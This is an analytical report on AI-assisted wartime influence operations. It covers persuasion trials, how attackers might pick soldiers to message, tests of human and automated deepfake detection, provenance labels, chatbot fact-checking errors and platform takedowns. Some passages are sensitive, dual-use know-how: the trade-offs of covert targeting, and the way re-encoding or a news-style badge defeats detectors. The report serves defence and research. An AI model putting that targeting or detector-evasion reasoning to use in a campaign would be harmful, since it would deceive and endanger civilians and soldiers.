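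Making a message relevant to its readers' situation may help more than using personal data about them. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies to hateful posts can be more persuasive when they are tailored to the context of those posts. An attacker can often tailor messages to a situation without any personal profiles. For example, a message that names the bridge a battalion is defending is relevant to everyone in the battalion.

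Wrong personal data can make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, appeals written for a different kind of person than the reader did worse than generic ones in both studies. A soldier told that his wife is waiting for him in a town she left two years ago will probably think the message is a trick. Stolen records go out of date, so an operator who relies on them would often make such mistakes.

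None of these trials used information like that in the profiles of possible informants in Syria, such as debts and relatives in danger. They also tested persuasion, not intimidation. A text that tells a soldier his mother's address may frighten him without making any argument, and no ethics board would let researchers send one. The small gains from targeting by age and party membership are weak evidence of how such threats would affect people.

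### Finding the soldiers who are ready to leave

Operators can also use personal data to decide whom to contact, whatever the message says. Suppose that 1 percent of an army's 500,000 soldiers, or 5,000, are ready to desert. The attacker's model finds 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other soldiers.

The model flags 4,000 soldiers who are ready to desert and 49,500 who are not. The share of flagged soldiers who are ready is:

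4,000 / (4,000 + 49,500) ≈ 7.5%

A flagged soldier is about seven and a half times as likely to be ready to leave as a soldier picked at random. But more than nine in ten messages still go to soldiers who are not ready to leave, because they outnumber those who are by 99 to 1. Another 1,000 soldiers who are ready to leave receive no message.

If messages are free and do the sender no harm, it is better to send the same one to everybody. If one in ten of the ready soldiers who get the message deserts, and nobody else does, messaging the whole army produces 500 desertions, while messaging only the flagged soldiers produces 400. A tailored message to the flagged soldiers would have to work 25 percent better to match that. In the 2025 trials, tailoring added 0.43 points to a typical effect of 9.4, an improvement of about 5 percent. This is far less than the 25 percent needed, though the comparison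 is rough because those trials measured opinions.

Choosing recipients makes more sense if each contact takes a lot of time. A 14-minute conversation with every soldier would take about 117,000 hours, compared with 12,500 hours for the flagged ones. That difference would be reason enough for human recruiters to contact only the flagged soldiers. AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, so saving time is much less of a reason for it to target.

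Secrecy is the better reason. Suppose one recipient in 10,000 reports the message to a commander. The table also includes a stricter model, which finds only 20 percent of the ready soldiers but wrongly flags just 0.2 percent of the others.

| Recipients | Messages | Ready soldiers reached | Share of recipients who are ready | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
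| Soldiers flagged by the first model | 53,500 | 4,000 | 7.5% | About 5 |
| Soldiers flagged by the stricter model | 1,990 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.2 |

The first model's list is still far too long to keep secret. The stricter list gives about an 82 percent chance that nobody reports anything, but at the same success rate it yields only 100 desertions. An attacker might accept so few before the invasion, when one report could give away the plan. Once bombs are falling, there is little left to hide, and messaging everyone becomes the obvious choice. The documented cases fit this pattern. The hackers of the Iranian prayer app sent its users the same alerts after the first explosions, while the operator looking for informants in Syria approached selected people over several days.

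Real error rates would probably be higher than the invented ones. A model that predicts desertion needs records of past deserters to learn from, and outsiders rarely have many. People who complain about the army online may still fight when their town is under attack. But a misdirected message can still help the sender, because officers who discover that hundreds of their soldiers have received one may start to distrust the loyal ones.

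### From a survey to an invasion

Participants in the persuasion trials were volunteers, mostly paid, and were not in danger. Fear could change the results in either direction. A frightened person may act on the first clear instruction, or may ignore strangers and wait to hear from someone familiar. The trials cannot show which reaction is more common.

The sender would also be different. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they saw ChatGPT as politically biased. A soldier has much better reasons to distrust a message from the army that is shelling him. Operators try to overcome this distrust by using a hacked app or the face of the soldier's own president. But a fake order relies on obedience rather than persuasion, so the trials of AI persuasion provide almost no evidence of whether it would work.

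Time is another obstacle. The median conversation in the trials against expert persuaders lasted 14 minutes, and the AI was most effective when it could present many facts. Few soldiers under fire will chat with a stranger for that long, and a phone alert has room for one or two claims. The 200-word messages from 2025 are a closer comparison, but they are still much longer than an alert, and people read them because they had agreed to take part in a study.

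In the trials of AI conversations, nobody argued against the persuader. A government under attack would respond, as Zelensky did within minutes of the surrender deepfake. The experiment in Russia shows that a rebuttal can make a story less credible whether or not the rebuttal is honest, so AI persuasion would probably have smaller effects in a conflict than in the trials. An attacker who first takes down the government's websites and broadcasters could bring conditions closer to those in the trials.

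A soldier's decision to stay or leave also depends on what others in his unit do. A soldier who is convinced the war is lost may stay because his friends are staying, and a few departures may cause a whole unit to leave. Trials that test each person alone at a screen don't measure either effect, so even a correct estimate for individuals could be badly wrong for a battalion.

The operators are best placed to run a more realistic experiment. If hackers sent an alert to a random half of an app's users and had location data for all of them, they could compare how many phones left barracks in each group. No evidence has emerged that anyone has done this.

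### Commanders and leaders

None of these persuasion trials recruited military commanders or heads of government, and members of the public are a poor substitute for them. Commanders have staff, secure communications and training, but they also have to act quickly on incomplete reports, and an attacker can study each of them for months. The false-alarm calculation does not apply in the same way, because the attacker already knows who these targets are.

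The closest experiment tested intelligence analysts, who advise decision-makers. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that training helped analysts tell real pictures from AI-made ones. Outside a test, an analyst would also have to convince a superior in time, and the superior might already have seen the picture on television.

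In June 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with someone they believed was Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, and became suspicious only when he started asking odd questions. Two pro-Kremlin Russian comedians claimed responsibility for the hoax. Twomey and colleagues think the pair probably reused clips from an earlier interview or altered the lip movements, rather than creating a full deepfake. The mayors had time to notice that something was wrong, and nothing urgent depended on the call. A garrison commander who received a similar call from a supposed superior on the first night of an invasion, with other lines down, would have fewer ways to check.

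## Tests of detection

People can check whether a war video is fake by looking for flaws, running detection software, looking for a digital label, or investigating the accounts that shared it. Each method has exposed some fakes. But in recent tests, both people and software missed many AI-made videos and mistook genuine ones for AI. Most files carry no label, and investigating a network of accounts usually takes much longer than the first hours of a war.

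### Is it synthetic, is it false, and who organised it?

Someone who asks whether a war video is "fake" may want to know whether AI made the file, whether the claim attached to it is false, or who organised its spread. These questions can have different answers.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The Iranian government reported more than 100 deaths. Some monarchist accounts blamed a failed Iranian missile and posted a picture of the supposed launch. New Lines Magazine reports that the picture came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains that are not visible from Minab. Other posts claimed that Iran had confessed. PolitiFact found no such confession and reported that one of these posts had 5.6 million views by the next afternoon.

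A perfect AI detector would have classified the Zanjan picture as genuine, and it could not have assessed a written claim about a confession.

| Material | Is the file synthetic? | Is the claim false? | Who organised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at Evin prison, June 2025 | Yes | No, Israel was bombing the prison | PRISONBREAK, probably for Israel |
| Wrecked American radar in Qatar, 2026 | Yes | Partly, since Iran had damaged the radar | The Tehran Times posted it openly, but its maker is unknown |
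| "Failed missile" at Minab, 2026 | No | Yes | Unknown |
| "Iran confessed" posts, 2026 | Not applicable to a written claim | Yes | Unknown |
| Graves of the Minab victims, 2026 | No | No | No sign of an operation |

People still share real footage with false captions. Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) is an example from October. Most of the false items fact-checkers examined in June 2025 were also old or mislabelled footage, so AI detectors could not have exposed them. Investigators have to look for earlier copies and compare landmarks, weather and shadows with the supposed place and time.

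### Judging by eye

Viewers usually look for things that AI models get wrong, such as merging bodies or objects that change between shots. Fittarelli and colleagues found several such errors in a music video that PRISONBREAK shared. One singer's neck tattoo appeared twice in one clip and disappeared in another.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most relevant to war. The researchers collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events, and had nine video generators continue the first frame of each. Twenty reviewers then judged whether silent clips were real or AI-made. They identified AI-made clips 60.3 percent of the time, but only 40.7 percent of the time when the clips came from Seedance 2.0, the most convincing generator. They wrongly called real clips AI-made 22.8 percent of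 the time.

Other studies found similar averages. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults classified 62.5 percent of everyday clips correctly. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found 60 percent accuracy among 87 people, but only 43 percent on clips generated from text alone, of which there were just six. The 80 participants in *FakeParts* (2025) did better, at 75.3 percent, and beat every automated method in the study. Many of the clips in that study were real videos with parts altered, and the obvious changes of style were easy to spot. Human accuracy therefore depends heavily on the clips, and it will probably fall as generators improve.

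Xue and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of their judgements. On average, participants predicted their own scores well but overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain about their judgements were more willing to share the videos. This is a reason to doubt that the most confident users will stop a fake from spreading, although the study does not show that overconfidence made participants more willing to share.

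In the first hours of a war, doubting real footage can do as much harm as believing fakes, and people who want to find a flaw in a blurred phone video usually can. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that opposition and diaspora accounts dismissed verified images of the Minab victims for reasons such as "the lighting is too good".

### Detection software

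Developers train a detector on files labelled real or AI-made. The detector gives each new file a score, and the user treats files that score above a chosen threshold as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real files. Researchers often report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. A detector that scores files at random has an AUC of 50 percent.

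Detectors do much worse on fakes from social media than on laboratory collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on material that had circulated in 2024. The detectors' average AUC was 50 percent lower for video and 45 percent lower for images than on the academic datasets originally used to test them. Poor tuning explains some of the gap. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) adjusted one simple detector and reached 81 percent accuracy on the same collection, close to the best commercial tool's 82 percent.

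*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detection tools on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly about American politics, that circulated between 2018 and September 2025. The best commercial tool classified 93.5 percent of the images correctly. The published rates imply that it missed 11 of 199 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 32 real images. Thirty-two real images are too few to establish a reliable false-alarm rate, but a rate of one in eight would be very high for a newsroom checking mostly genuine pictures.

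The video results were worse, with three commercial tools scoring 77, 75 and 45 percent. A program that called every video fake would have scored about 82 percent, because most of the videos were fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in its own test, where answering "fake" every time gives 79 percent accuracy. A vendor's accuracy figure means little without the share of real files that its tool wrongly flags as fake. One of the three video tools also rejects files without a large enough face, so it can't check most footage of a bombed building.

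Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on their crisis clips. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of real videos, the detectors caught on average 3 to 8 percent of the fakes, depending on the generator. The researchers made these clips for the test, so detection rates may differ for fakes that circulate in a war. The same detectors did even worse on clips that one of the generators made from text alone, so starting the crisis clips from a real frame does not seem to explain the failure.

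To simulate what happens to a video on social media, the researchers also re-encoded the clips, halved their resolution, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a news badge. Detectors built on AI models that process both pictures and text caught 46 percent of the original fakes. Re-encoding alone cut the rate to 29.9 percent, adding the badge cut it further to 14 percent, and all four changes together cut it to 1.4 percent. The badge did not alter the scene, so the detectors seem to have treated the look of a news broadcast as a sign of authenticity. PRISONBREAK's operators gave their Evin video the same look by putting it into a counterfeit BBC Persian summary.

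Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, likewise found that ordinary JPEG compression could significantly reduce detectors' performance on images. Lin and colleagues found that extra compression or blurring had little effect, probably because their files had already gone through social media. Neither Lin's team nor Liang's tested cropping, which could remove a telltale flaw at the edge of a picture.

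Detectors may also miss clips from new generators because they have learned features specific to older ones. One detector in Liang's study had apparently learned to treat a length of exactly five seconds as a sign of AI. It caught 34 percent of one generator's clips when their lengths varied, and 96 percent when they all lasted about five seconds. The researchers removed most of this bias by replacing the time stamps in the detector's input with frame numbers.

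Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, collected 2,884 images through fact-checkers' articles and made another 5,439 with 19 recent generators. Retraining two detectors on these images raised their average accuracy by about 8 and 9 percent. But fact-checkers must expose fakes before developers can train detectors on them, so retraining would help more in the second week of a war than on the first morning. An attacker who knows when the war will start can also save a new or privately modified generator for that morning.

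### Why half the alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because most war videos are real. Suppose people post 100,000 videos in the first days of a war and 5 percent are synthetic. A detector that catches 90 percent of the synthetic videos and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones would flag 4,500 synthetic videos and 4,750 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
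|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Real | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 9,250 | 90,750 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged videos that are real is:

4,750 / 9,250 ≈ 51%

Only about half of the videos this detector flags are therefore synthetic, although the vendor could truthfully advertise about 95 percent accuracy. Among the videos it does not flag, about one in 180 is synthetic.

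The result depends on which videos people check and which detector they use. If a newsroom tests only suspicious clips and 20 percent of them are synthetic, about 82 percent of the videos it flags will be synthetic. A detector that flags 5 percent of fakes and 5 percent of real videos, roughly the level of the seven detectors in Liang's test, is no better than picking videos at random. At their error rates, the human reviewers would flag about 24,700 of the 100,000 videos, and 88 percent of those would be real.

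False alarms help anyone who wants to deny an atrocity. Brookings reports that during the 2026 war some open-source investigators used supposed AI-detection tools to deny authentic images. In the example, 4,750 real videos are labeled fake by a technical-looking result, and some of them could show dead civilians. A motivated user can also try several detectors. If ten detectors each flag 5 percent of real videos and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one flags a given real video is about 40 percent. The user can then post a screenshot of that result and leave out the other nine.

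Investigators can reduce selective reporting by agreeing in advance which detectors to use and publishing every result. When two detectors flag a video, the evidence is stronger than when only one does, but the second adds less if both were trained on the same data, because they may make the same mistakes.

### Provenance data and watermarks

A label added when a file is created could avoid some of this guesswork. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or program attaches a record of the file's origin and signs it cryptographically. The signature depends on the file's contents, so software can tell if someone has since changed the file or the record. A watermark such as Google's SynthID instead hides a signal in the picture itself. *VendorBench-100* calls both methods valuable but dependent on voluntary adoption.

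An intact signature or a clear watermark is good evidence about a file, but it does not settle whether the claim made with the file is true. A watermark may mean only that someone used AI to sharpen a genuine photograph. A signed video can still have a false caption, although a signed date from 2020 would have quickly shown that the video of the market fire in the UAE was old.

A missing label does not show whether a file is real or synthetic, because most files have none. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign pictures, most AI models do not embed provenance data, and most platforms do not show it to users. In the war with Iran, she said, provenance "isn't yet a factor". Suppose half of the 5,000 synthetic videos in the example have a readable watermark. A watermark check could not distinguish the other 2,500 from the 95,000 real videos, which have no watermark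 either. Those 2,500 would probably include the most dangerous ones, since a covert operator can choose a generator that adds no mark.

Labels also disappear after a file is made. When someone uploads a video, the platform usually produces its own smaller copies, which lack the attached record unless the platform transfers it. Screenshots and screen recordings are new files without the record. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but heavy compression or deliberate editing may damage it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. The test used a single video, so it does not show how often labels survive.

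Brookings notes that X's rule against earning money from unlabelled AI war videos relies partly on metadata, which users can remove. Honest people may want to remove it too, so that their footage of a missile site or a police unit doesn't reveal where they were standing or which phone they used. Unsigned metadata, like that in the 2022 evacuation speeches, is just as easy to delete.

### Asking a chatbot

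Many users now ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Mentions of Grok, X's chatbot, rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on the first day of the 2026 war, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. Five days later X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

Grok misidentified images from Minab several times. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), it told users that real footage from the school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and that pictures of freshly dug graves came from Jakarta. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that Grok also placed the video in Kabul in 2021. Later on 1 March it correctly told some users that the footage came from Minab. Grok had given three locations for the same video within about a day, so people who asked at different times could get different answers and each believe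 they had verified it.

In these errors, Grok gave real footage of a recent event the wrong place and date, rather than misjudging whether it was AI-made. It probably matched the scene to older, better-documented school attacks because there was little reliable reporting on the new one. Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025) reports a similar mistake during the fighting that year, when Grok identified old footage of Khartoum airport as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base. In March 2026 it made both kinds of error about one fire in Glasgow, placing a video of the fire in Tel Aviv and labelling a genuine photograph of it as AI-made, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

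In the largest study of such answers, DFRLab analysed more than 100,000 posts in which users asked Grok about the June 2025 war during its first three days. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that more than 300 of Grok's replies concerned one AI-made video of a bombed airport. Grok said in some replies that the video probably showed real damage and in others that it was probably not authentic, sometimes within minutes. Its answers were more consistent when it drew on Community Notes, but those often take most of a day to appear.

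ChatGPT and Gemini also made mistakes in the same article's informal test. They recognised that an image did not come from the war but assigned it to the wrong military operations. Claude said it could not tell, which was a less satisfying but safer answer. In August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims, including some about wars, even after it had published corrections.

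Fact-checkers write about chatbots' errors much more often than their correct answers, so these cases do not show how often chatbots are wrong. Liang's test measures more fairly how well general-purpose models recognise AI-made video. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 63 percent across real and generated clips, while GPT-5.5 labelled almost every clip as real. Newer models have replaced both and may do better, but they will also have little to search in the first hour after a strike.

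### Finding the network

To find out who organised a campaign, investigators look for accounts that share several unusual traits, such as the posting hours, creation dates and stolen pictures that linked PRISONBREAK's accounts.

Common traits can also produce false alarms. Suppose investigators look for four unrelated traits, each found in one in ten ordinary accounts. On a platform with 100 million ordinary accounts, 10,000 would have all four by chance. One rare shared trait, such as an email address at the same obscure domain, can be better evidence than several common ones.

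PRISONBREAK shows that the method can work, but does not measure its accuracy. Nobody outside the operation has a full list of its accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how many the researchers missed or tell whether they included an innocent user.

AI weakens one of the most useful clues, identical wording across accounts, because a language model can word each account's posts differently. It does not automatically hide shared videos, working hours or account creation dates, although a careful operator could vary those too. Not all operators vary even the wording, and the Iranian deepfake campaign mentioned by Brookings still used identical captions in 2026.

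The first hours of a war are a bad time to start looking for such patterns, because thousands of strangers are sharing the same clips and hashtags. Fittarelli and colleagues published their findings on 14 October 2025, nearly four months after the Evin video, which by then had probably received almost all the views it ever would. Investigators can move much faster if they already know the network. PRISONBREAK had been posting heavily since January, so someone could in principle have identified it before the war and recognised its accounts when they posted about Evin. That would not have helped with the hack of the Iranian prayer app, because the hackers didn't need a network of accounts.

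## The record of platform takedowns and limits

After Meta and the EU restricted Russian state media in 2022, the outlets' posting and engagement dropped clearly, although the outlets and their supporters partly made up for the losses elsewhere. Covert networks tend to return after a platform removes them, and action against individual fake videos often comes too late to matter.

### The available measures

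| Measure | What it does | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a network | Deletes the accounts and pages behind one operation | Investigators connect the accounts |
| Removing one item | Deletes a post, and sometimes copies of it | A reviewer or program decides that it breaks a rule |
| Labelling | Leaves the post up with a warning or added context | Someone establishes that it is fake or misleading |
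| Reducing spread | Shows the post to fewer people | A program or fact-checker flags it |
| Cutting off revenue | Stops payments to the person who posted it | The platform catches someone it pays breaking a rule |
| Blocking state media | Makes an outlet unavailable in a country | A government gives an order, and many companies carry it out |
| Closing AI accounts | Stops an operator from using one company's models | The company notices the misuse |

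A platform can remove a network of accounts, and an AI company can close an account, without deciding whether a claim about the war is true. This helps in the first days of a war, when the facts are often unclear.

Nobody has measured how much closing AI accounts slows an influence operation, and a banned user can switch to a competing service or a downloadable model.

### Meta's removals in February and March 2022

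On 27 February 2022, the fourth day of the invasion of Ukraine, Meta announced that it had found about 40 accounts, pages and groups aimed at Ukraine (Gleicher and Agranovich, 2022, *Meta rolls out privacy & security measures to help people in Ukraine*). The accounts mainly sent people to the operators' own websites, where invented journalists called Ukraine a failed state. According to CBS News, the network had fewer than 4,000 followers on Facebook and fewer than 500 on Instagram. Meta blocked links to the websites, and Twitter banned more than a dozen related accounts.

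Nathaniel Gleicher, then Meta's head of security policy, said that such operations were "getting caught sooner", according to a report carried by WGCU (2022). The network's small following fits his claim, but Meta did not say how many people saw the posts. Axios' *Meta removed two disinformation campaigns targeting Ukraine* (2022) reports that Meta also linked the network to one it had removed in 2020, so the earlier removal had not permanently stopped the people involved.

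The second operation that Meta announced that day came from a hacking group called Ghostwriter. It broke into email accounts and used them to take over the social media accounts of Ukrainian soldiers and public figures. Meta reported in April that the hackers had used a handful of these accounts to post videos calling on the army to surrender, and that it had stopped people from sharing them. The hijacked accounts let Ghostwriter reach a soldier's friends in his name without building a following of its own.

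Meta removed the deepfake of Zelensky surrendering on the day it appeared, 16 March. This was probably the easiest case a platform could face, because Ukraine had warned of such a video two weeks earlier and Zelensky denied it within minutes. A fake of a little-known brigade commander would be much harder to judge, particularly if nobody could reach him. Meta's removal also did not stop the clip from spreading on VKontakte.

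### The EU ban on RT and Sputnik

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting or publishing online in its member states. In *Censorship in Democracy* (2024), Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues studied 775,616 English-language tweets about the war. They scored each tweet by whether its language was closer to that of Russian or Ukrainian officials. They then compared the change in scores in five EU countries with the change in Britain and Switzerland, which had not yet banned the outlets.

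The average pro-Russian slant fell by 63 percent among users who had previously replied to or retweeted the banned outlets, and by 17 percent among everyone else. The effect was clear in the first week but smaller and no longer statistically significant in the second. The most active spreaders of pro-Russian content seem to have been unaffected, and a few may have posted more to fill the gap.

A week-long effect would be disappointing in peacetime but could be valuable in the opening phase of a war. This ban, however, began on the invasion's seventh day, so it missed the first six days. The study covers only English tweets, although most of the countries in it mainly speak other languages, and it measures what people posted instead of what they believed.

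Internet providers carried out the ban unevenly. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) found that most providers that blocked the sites did so by refusing to look up their addresses in the domain name system. Users can get around this by switching to another look-up service, such as Google's. The outlets also opened copies of their sites at new addresses, and many providers left these unblocked. Of the networks that the researchers saw blocking RT's main site, 77 percent had started within three months. That is far too slow for the start of a war, although some networks may have started blocking before anyone tested them.

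Three years later, *Holding the line* (2025), an audit by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested 58 banned sites through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers blocked 247 of 1,044 attempts, or 24 percent. Many of the sites were obscure, but only nine of the 18 providers blocked even RT's main site. Slovakia's providers blocked nothing because the country's legal power to order blocking had expired in 2022.

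German providers blocked the banned sites most thoroughly, yet Germany also had the most visitors to them. Some Germans may have got around the blocks, and others may have used the many sites that remained open.

### Where the audience went

Meta went further than the EU required. It barred Russian state outlets from advertising anywhere in the world, put warnings on links to them and showed their posts to fewer people. *Faltering on Facebook, Ignored on Instagram* (Imas, Ferreira and Chandra, 2024) followed 298 of the outlets' pages and accounts for two years and found that posting fell by 55 percent and engagement by 94 percent.

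Fewer posts would lower engagement even if each one were as popular as before. But the outlets still published 45 percent as many posts and got only 6 percent as much engagement, so engagement per post fell by about 87 percent:

1 − (0.06 / 0.45) ≈ 0.87

Meta's limits probably caused much of this decline, but the study cannot separate their effect from other causes. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, so the outlets lost much of their home audience, and many foreign readers may have stopped trusting them after the invasion. The researchers' firm, Graphika, works with Meta.

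Some of the activity moved elsewhere. The Record reports that several outlets urged their Facebook followers to find them on other services. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) found that Russian state media promoted Telegram far more after the invasion and linked to Twitter slightly less. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) reported that covert Russian attempts on Meta's platforms had increased while state media's open activity had declined. In May 2025, ISD still found about 49,100 posts on X that linked to banned sites, from only about 2,450 accounts.

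None of these studies followed individual readers, so they do not show how much of the old audience moved. Many casual readers probably did not. People who installed a new app to keep following RT probably already agreed with it, so they were not the readers Russia most needed to persuade.

### Networks that come back

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, admits that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Its main example is Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that Meta first exposed in 2022. The campaign's daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped in late January 2026, then resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, shortly before its election. The people behind it also started smaller campaigns that worked differently.

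Meta says it usually blocks Doppelgänger's advertisements before anyone sees them. If so, this is the fastest measure on record, but Meta has had years to learn the campaign's patterns. It would have far less to recognise in a network built for a particular attack and first used on the morning of that attack.

The networks Meta removed had reached very different sizes:

| Network | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Followers |
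|---|---|---|
| Aimed at Ukraine, February 2022 | About 40 | Under 4,500 |
| Russian, aimed at the EU and Ukraine, 2026 | 21 | About 1,300 |
| Russian, aimed at Armenia's election, 2026 | 51 | About 20,000 |
| Run from France and Spain, probably for Russians, 2026 | 38 | About 190,000 |
| Israeli company with several clients, 2026 | 1,263 | About 280,000 |

The totals add Facebook and Instagram followers, so they count some people twice. The Israeli network's targets included Iran, where it spread anti-government messages. An Iranian network that posed as American activists had about 79,400 Instagram followers, according to *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), a summary of the same report by the campaign group Combat Antisemitism Movement.

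Some followers were probably fake. Meta rarely says when a network started or how many people saw its posts, so the figures do not show how quickly it acted. Every network described in the report used generative AI in some way, but Meta still found them through their behaviour and technical traces.

One of the report's fraud cases may matter more for a future war. Someone in Pakistan had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant. Meta thinks they were being held for sale as "pre-aged" accounts. Platforms tend to be suspicious of new accounts, so an attacker who knows when a war will start could buy old ones shortly beforehand.

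X has been less open about its enforcement. Fittarelli and colleagues sent it the list of PRISONBREAK accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when they published two weeks later. The network was still posting at the time of writing. X may have removed accounts later without announcing it, but even if it had acted the day it received the list, that would have been 99 days after the fake video of Evin prison.

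### The video from Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel started bombing Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and presented it as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The video drew more than 700,000 views.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes how each safeguard against the video failed. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's software never passed it to a human reviewer. Another program sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but they never reviewed it. The news agency AFP had already debunked a very similar video, but Meta applies fact-checkers' ratings only to nearly identical copies, and the text added over this one may have prevented a match.

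Meta could automatically label still images that carried AI metadata, but for video it relied on users to disclose their use of AI. Only its in-house policy teams could apply a stronger "High Risk AI" label. They did not review the video until after the Board had taken the case, and then decided it was too late for a label to matter. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for the war, but this did not change its automated moderation.

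According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Board ruled on 10 March 2026, almost nine months after the post. It decided that Meta should have applied the stronger label but did not have to remove the video, because the video was unlikely to lead to violence. The label would have reduced the video's spread only by showing a pop-up to people who tried to share it. Some members therefore also wanted Meta to stop recommending such videos.

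The page disappeared only because the Board asked who ran it. Meta then investigated and disabled three accounts for offences such as using a false identity and faking engagement. Meta could have done this in June, and no one would have needed to establish what had happened in Haifa.

The Board picks difficult cases, so this one does not show how often Meta fails. But the weaknesses the Board found were in general procedures that also applied to other videos.

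### X's payments and Community Notes

In the first week of the 2026 war with Iran, X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-made war videos without saying so, and exclude them permanently for a second offence. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying that today's AI made it "trivial to create content that can mislead people". X would look for violations through Community Notes and AI metadata, according to Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage* (2026).

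There is little evidence that the rule changed much in its first two weeks. AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* found many new fakes from accounts that pay for a blue check mark. One such account posted a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames and ignored Bier's request to label it. The video stayed up and passed two million views. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had suspended from payments.

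These examples show that X missed some violations, but they don't show whether the rule deterred others. To find out, researchers could compare unlabelled AI war videos from accounts in the programme with those from accounts outside it, before and after the announcement. X has the payment records they would need.

The rule would not stop a covert operation even if X enforced it perfectly, because a government does not need X's money and the rule does not cover old footage with a false caption. It could still reduce the number of fakes that make a covert operation hard to spot.

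Enforcing the rule through Community Notes is slow because the median note takes about 18 hours to appear. More than 90 percent of notes are never published, according to a 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas cited by AFP, and Brookings found that the share rated helpful had fallen over time.

A low share of published notes is not always a bad sign, because some notes are wrong or unnecessary. But it limits what the system can achieve. Suppose that one note in ten appears and that each published note cuts a post's total views by 5.5 percent, the estimate from Slaughter and colleagues' study. With one note per post, the average saving across all the posts that received a note is:

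0.10 × 5.5% = 0.55%

A company with its own moderators can reassign them to cover a war within hours. X and, increasingly, Meta depend instead on volunteers who write and rate notes, and Brookings points out that neither company can control who participates on a given day.

### Who can act in late 2026

Platforms have fewer people for this work than in 2022. In early 2024 Australia's online safety regulator reported that X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent worldwide since Elon Musk bought the company. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with user-written notes, although it still worked with fact-checkers in other countries when the Oversight Board ruled on the Haifa video. Many of the local organisations that warn Meta about dangerous posts told the Board that the company had become less responsive, partly because it had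 cut its own teams.

AI may replace some of this work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's first use of more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Such systems could review every reported war video within minutes, which would have helped in the Haifa case. But an AI system has no better way than a person to verify what happened in a city that no reporter has reached.

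Lawmakers added a crisis power to the EU's Digital Services Act after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can order the largest platforms to assess whether they are contributing to a serious threat to public security or health in the EU, and to take proportionate steps of their own choosing against it. An order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

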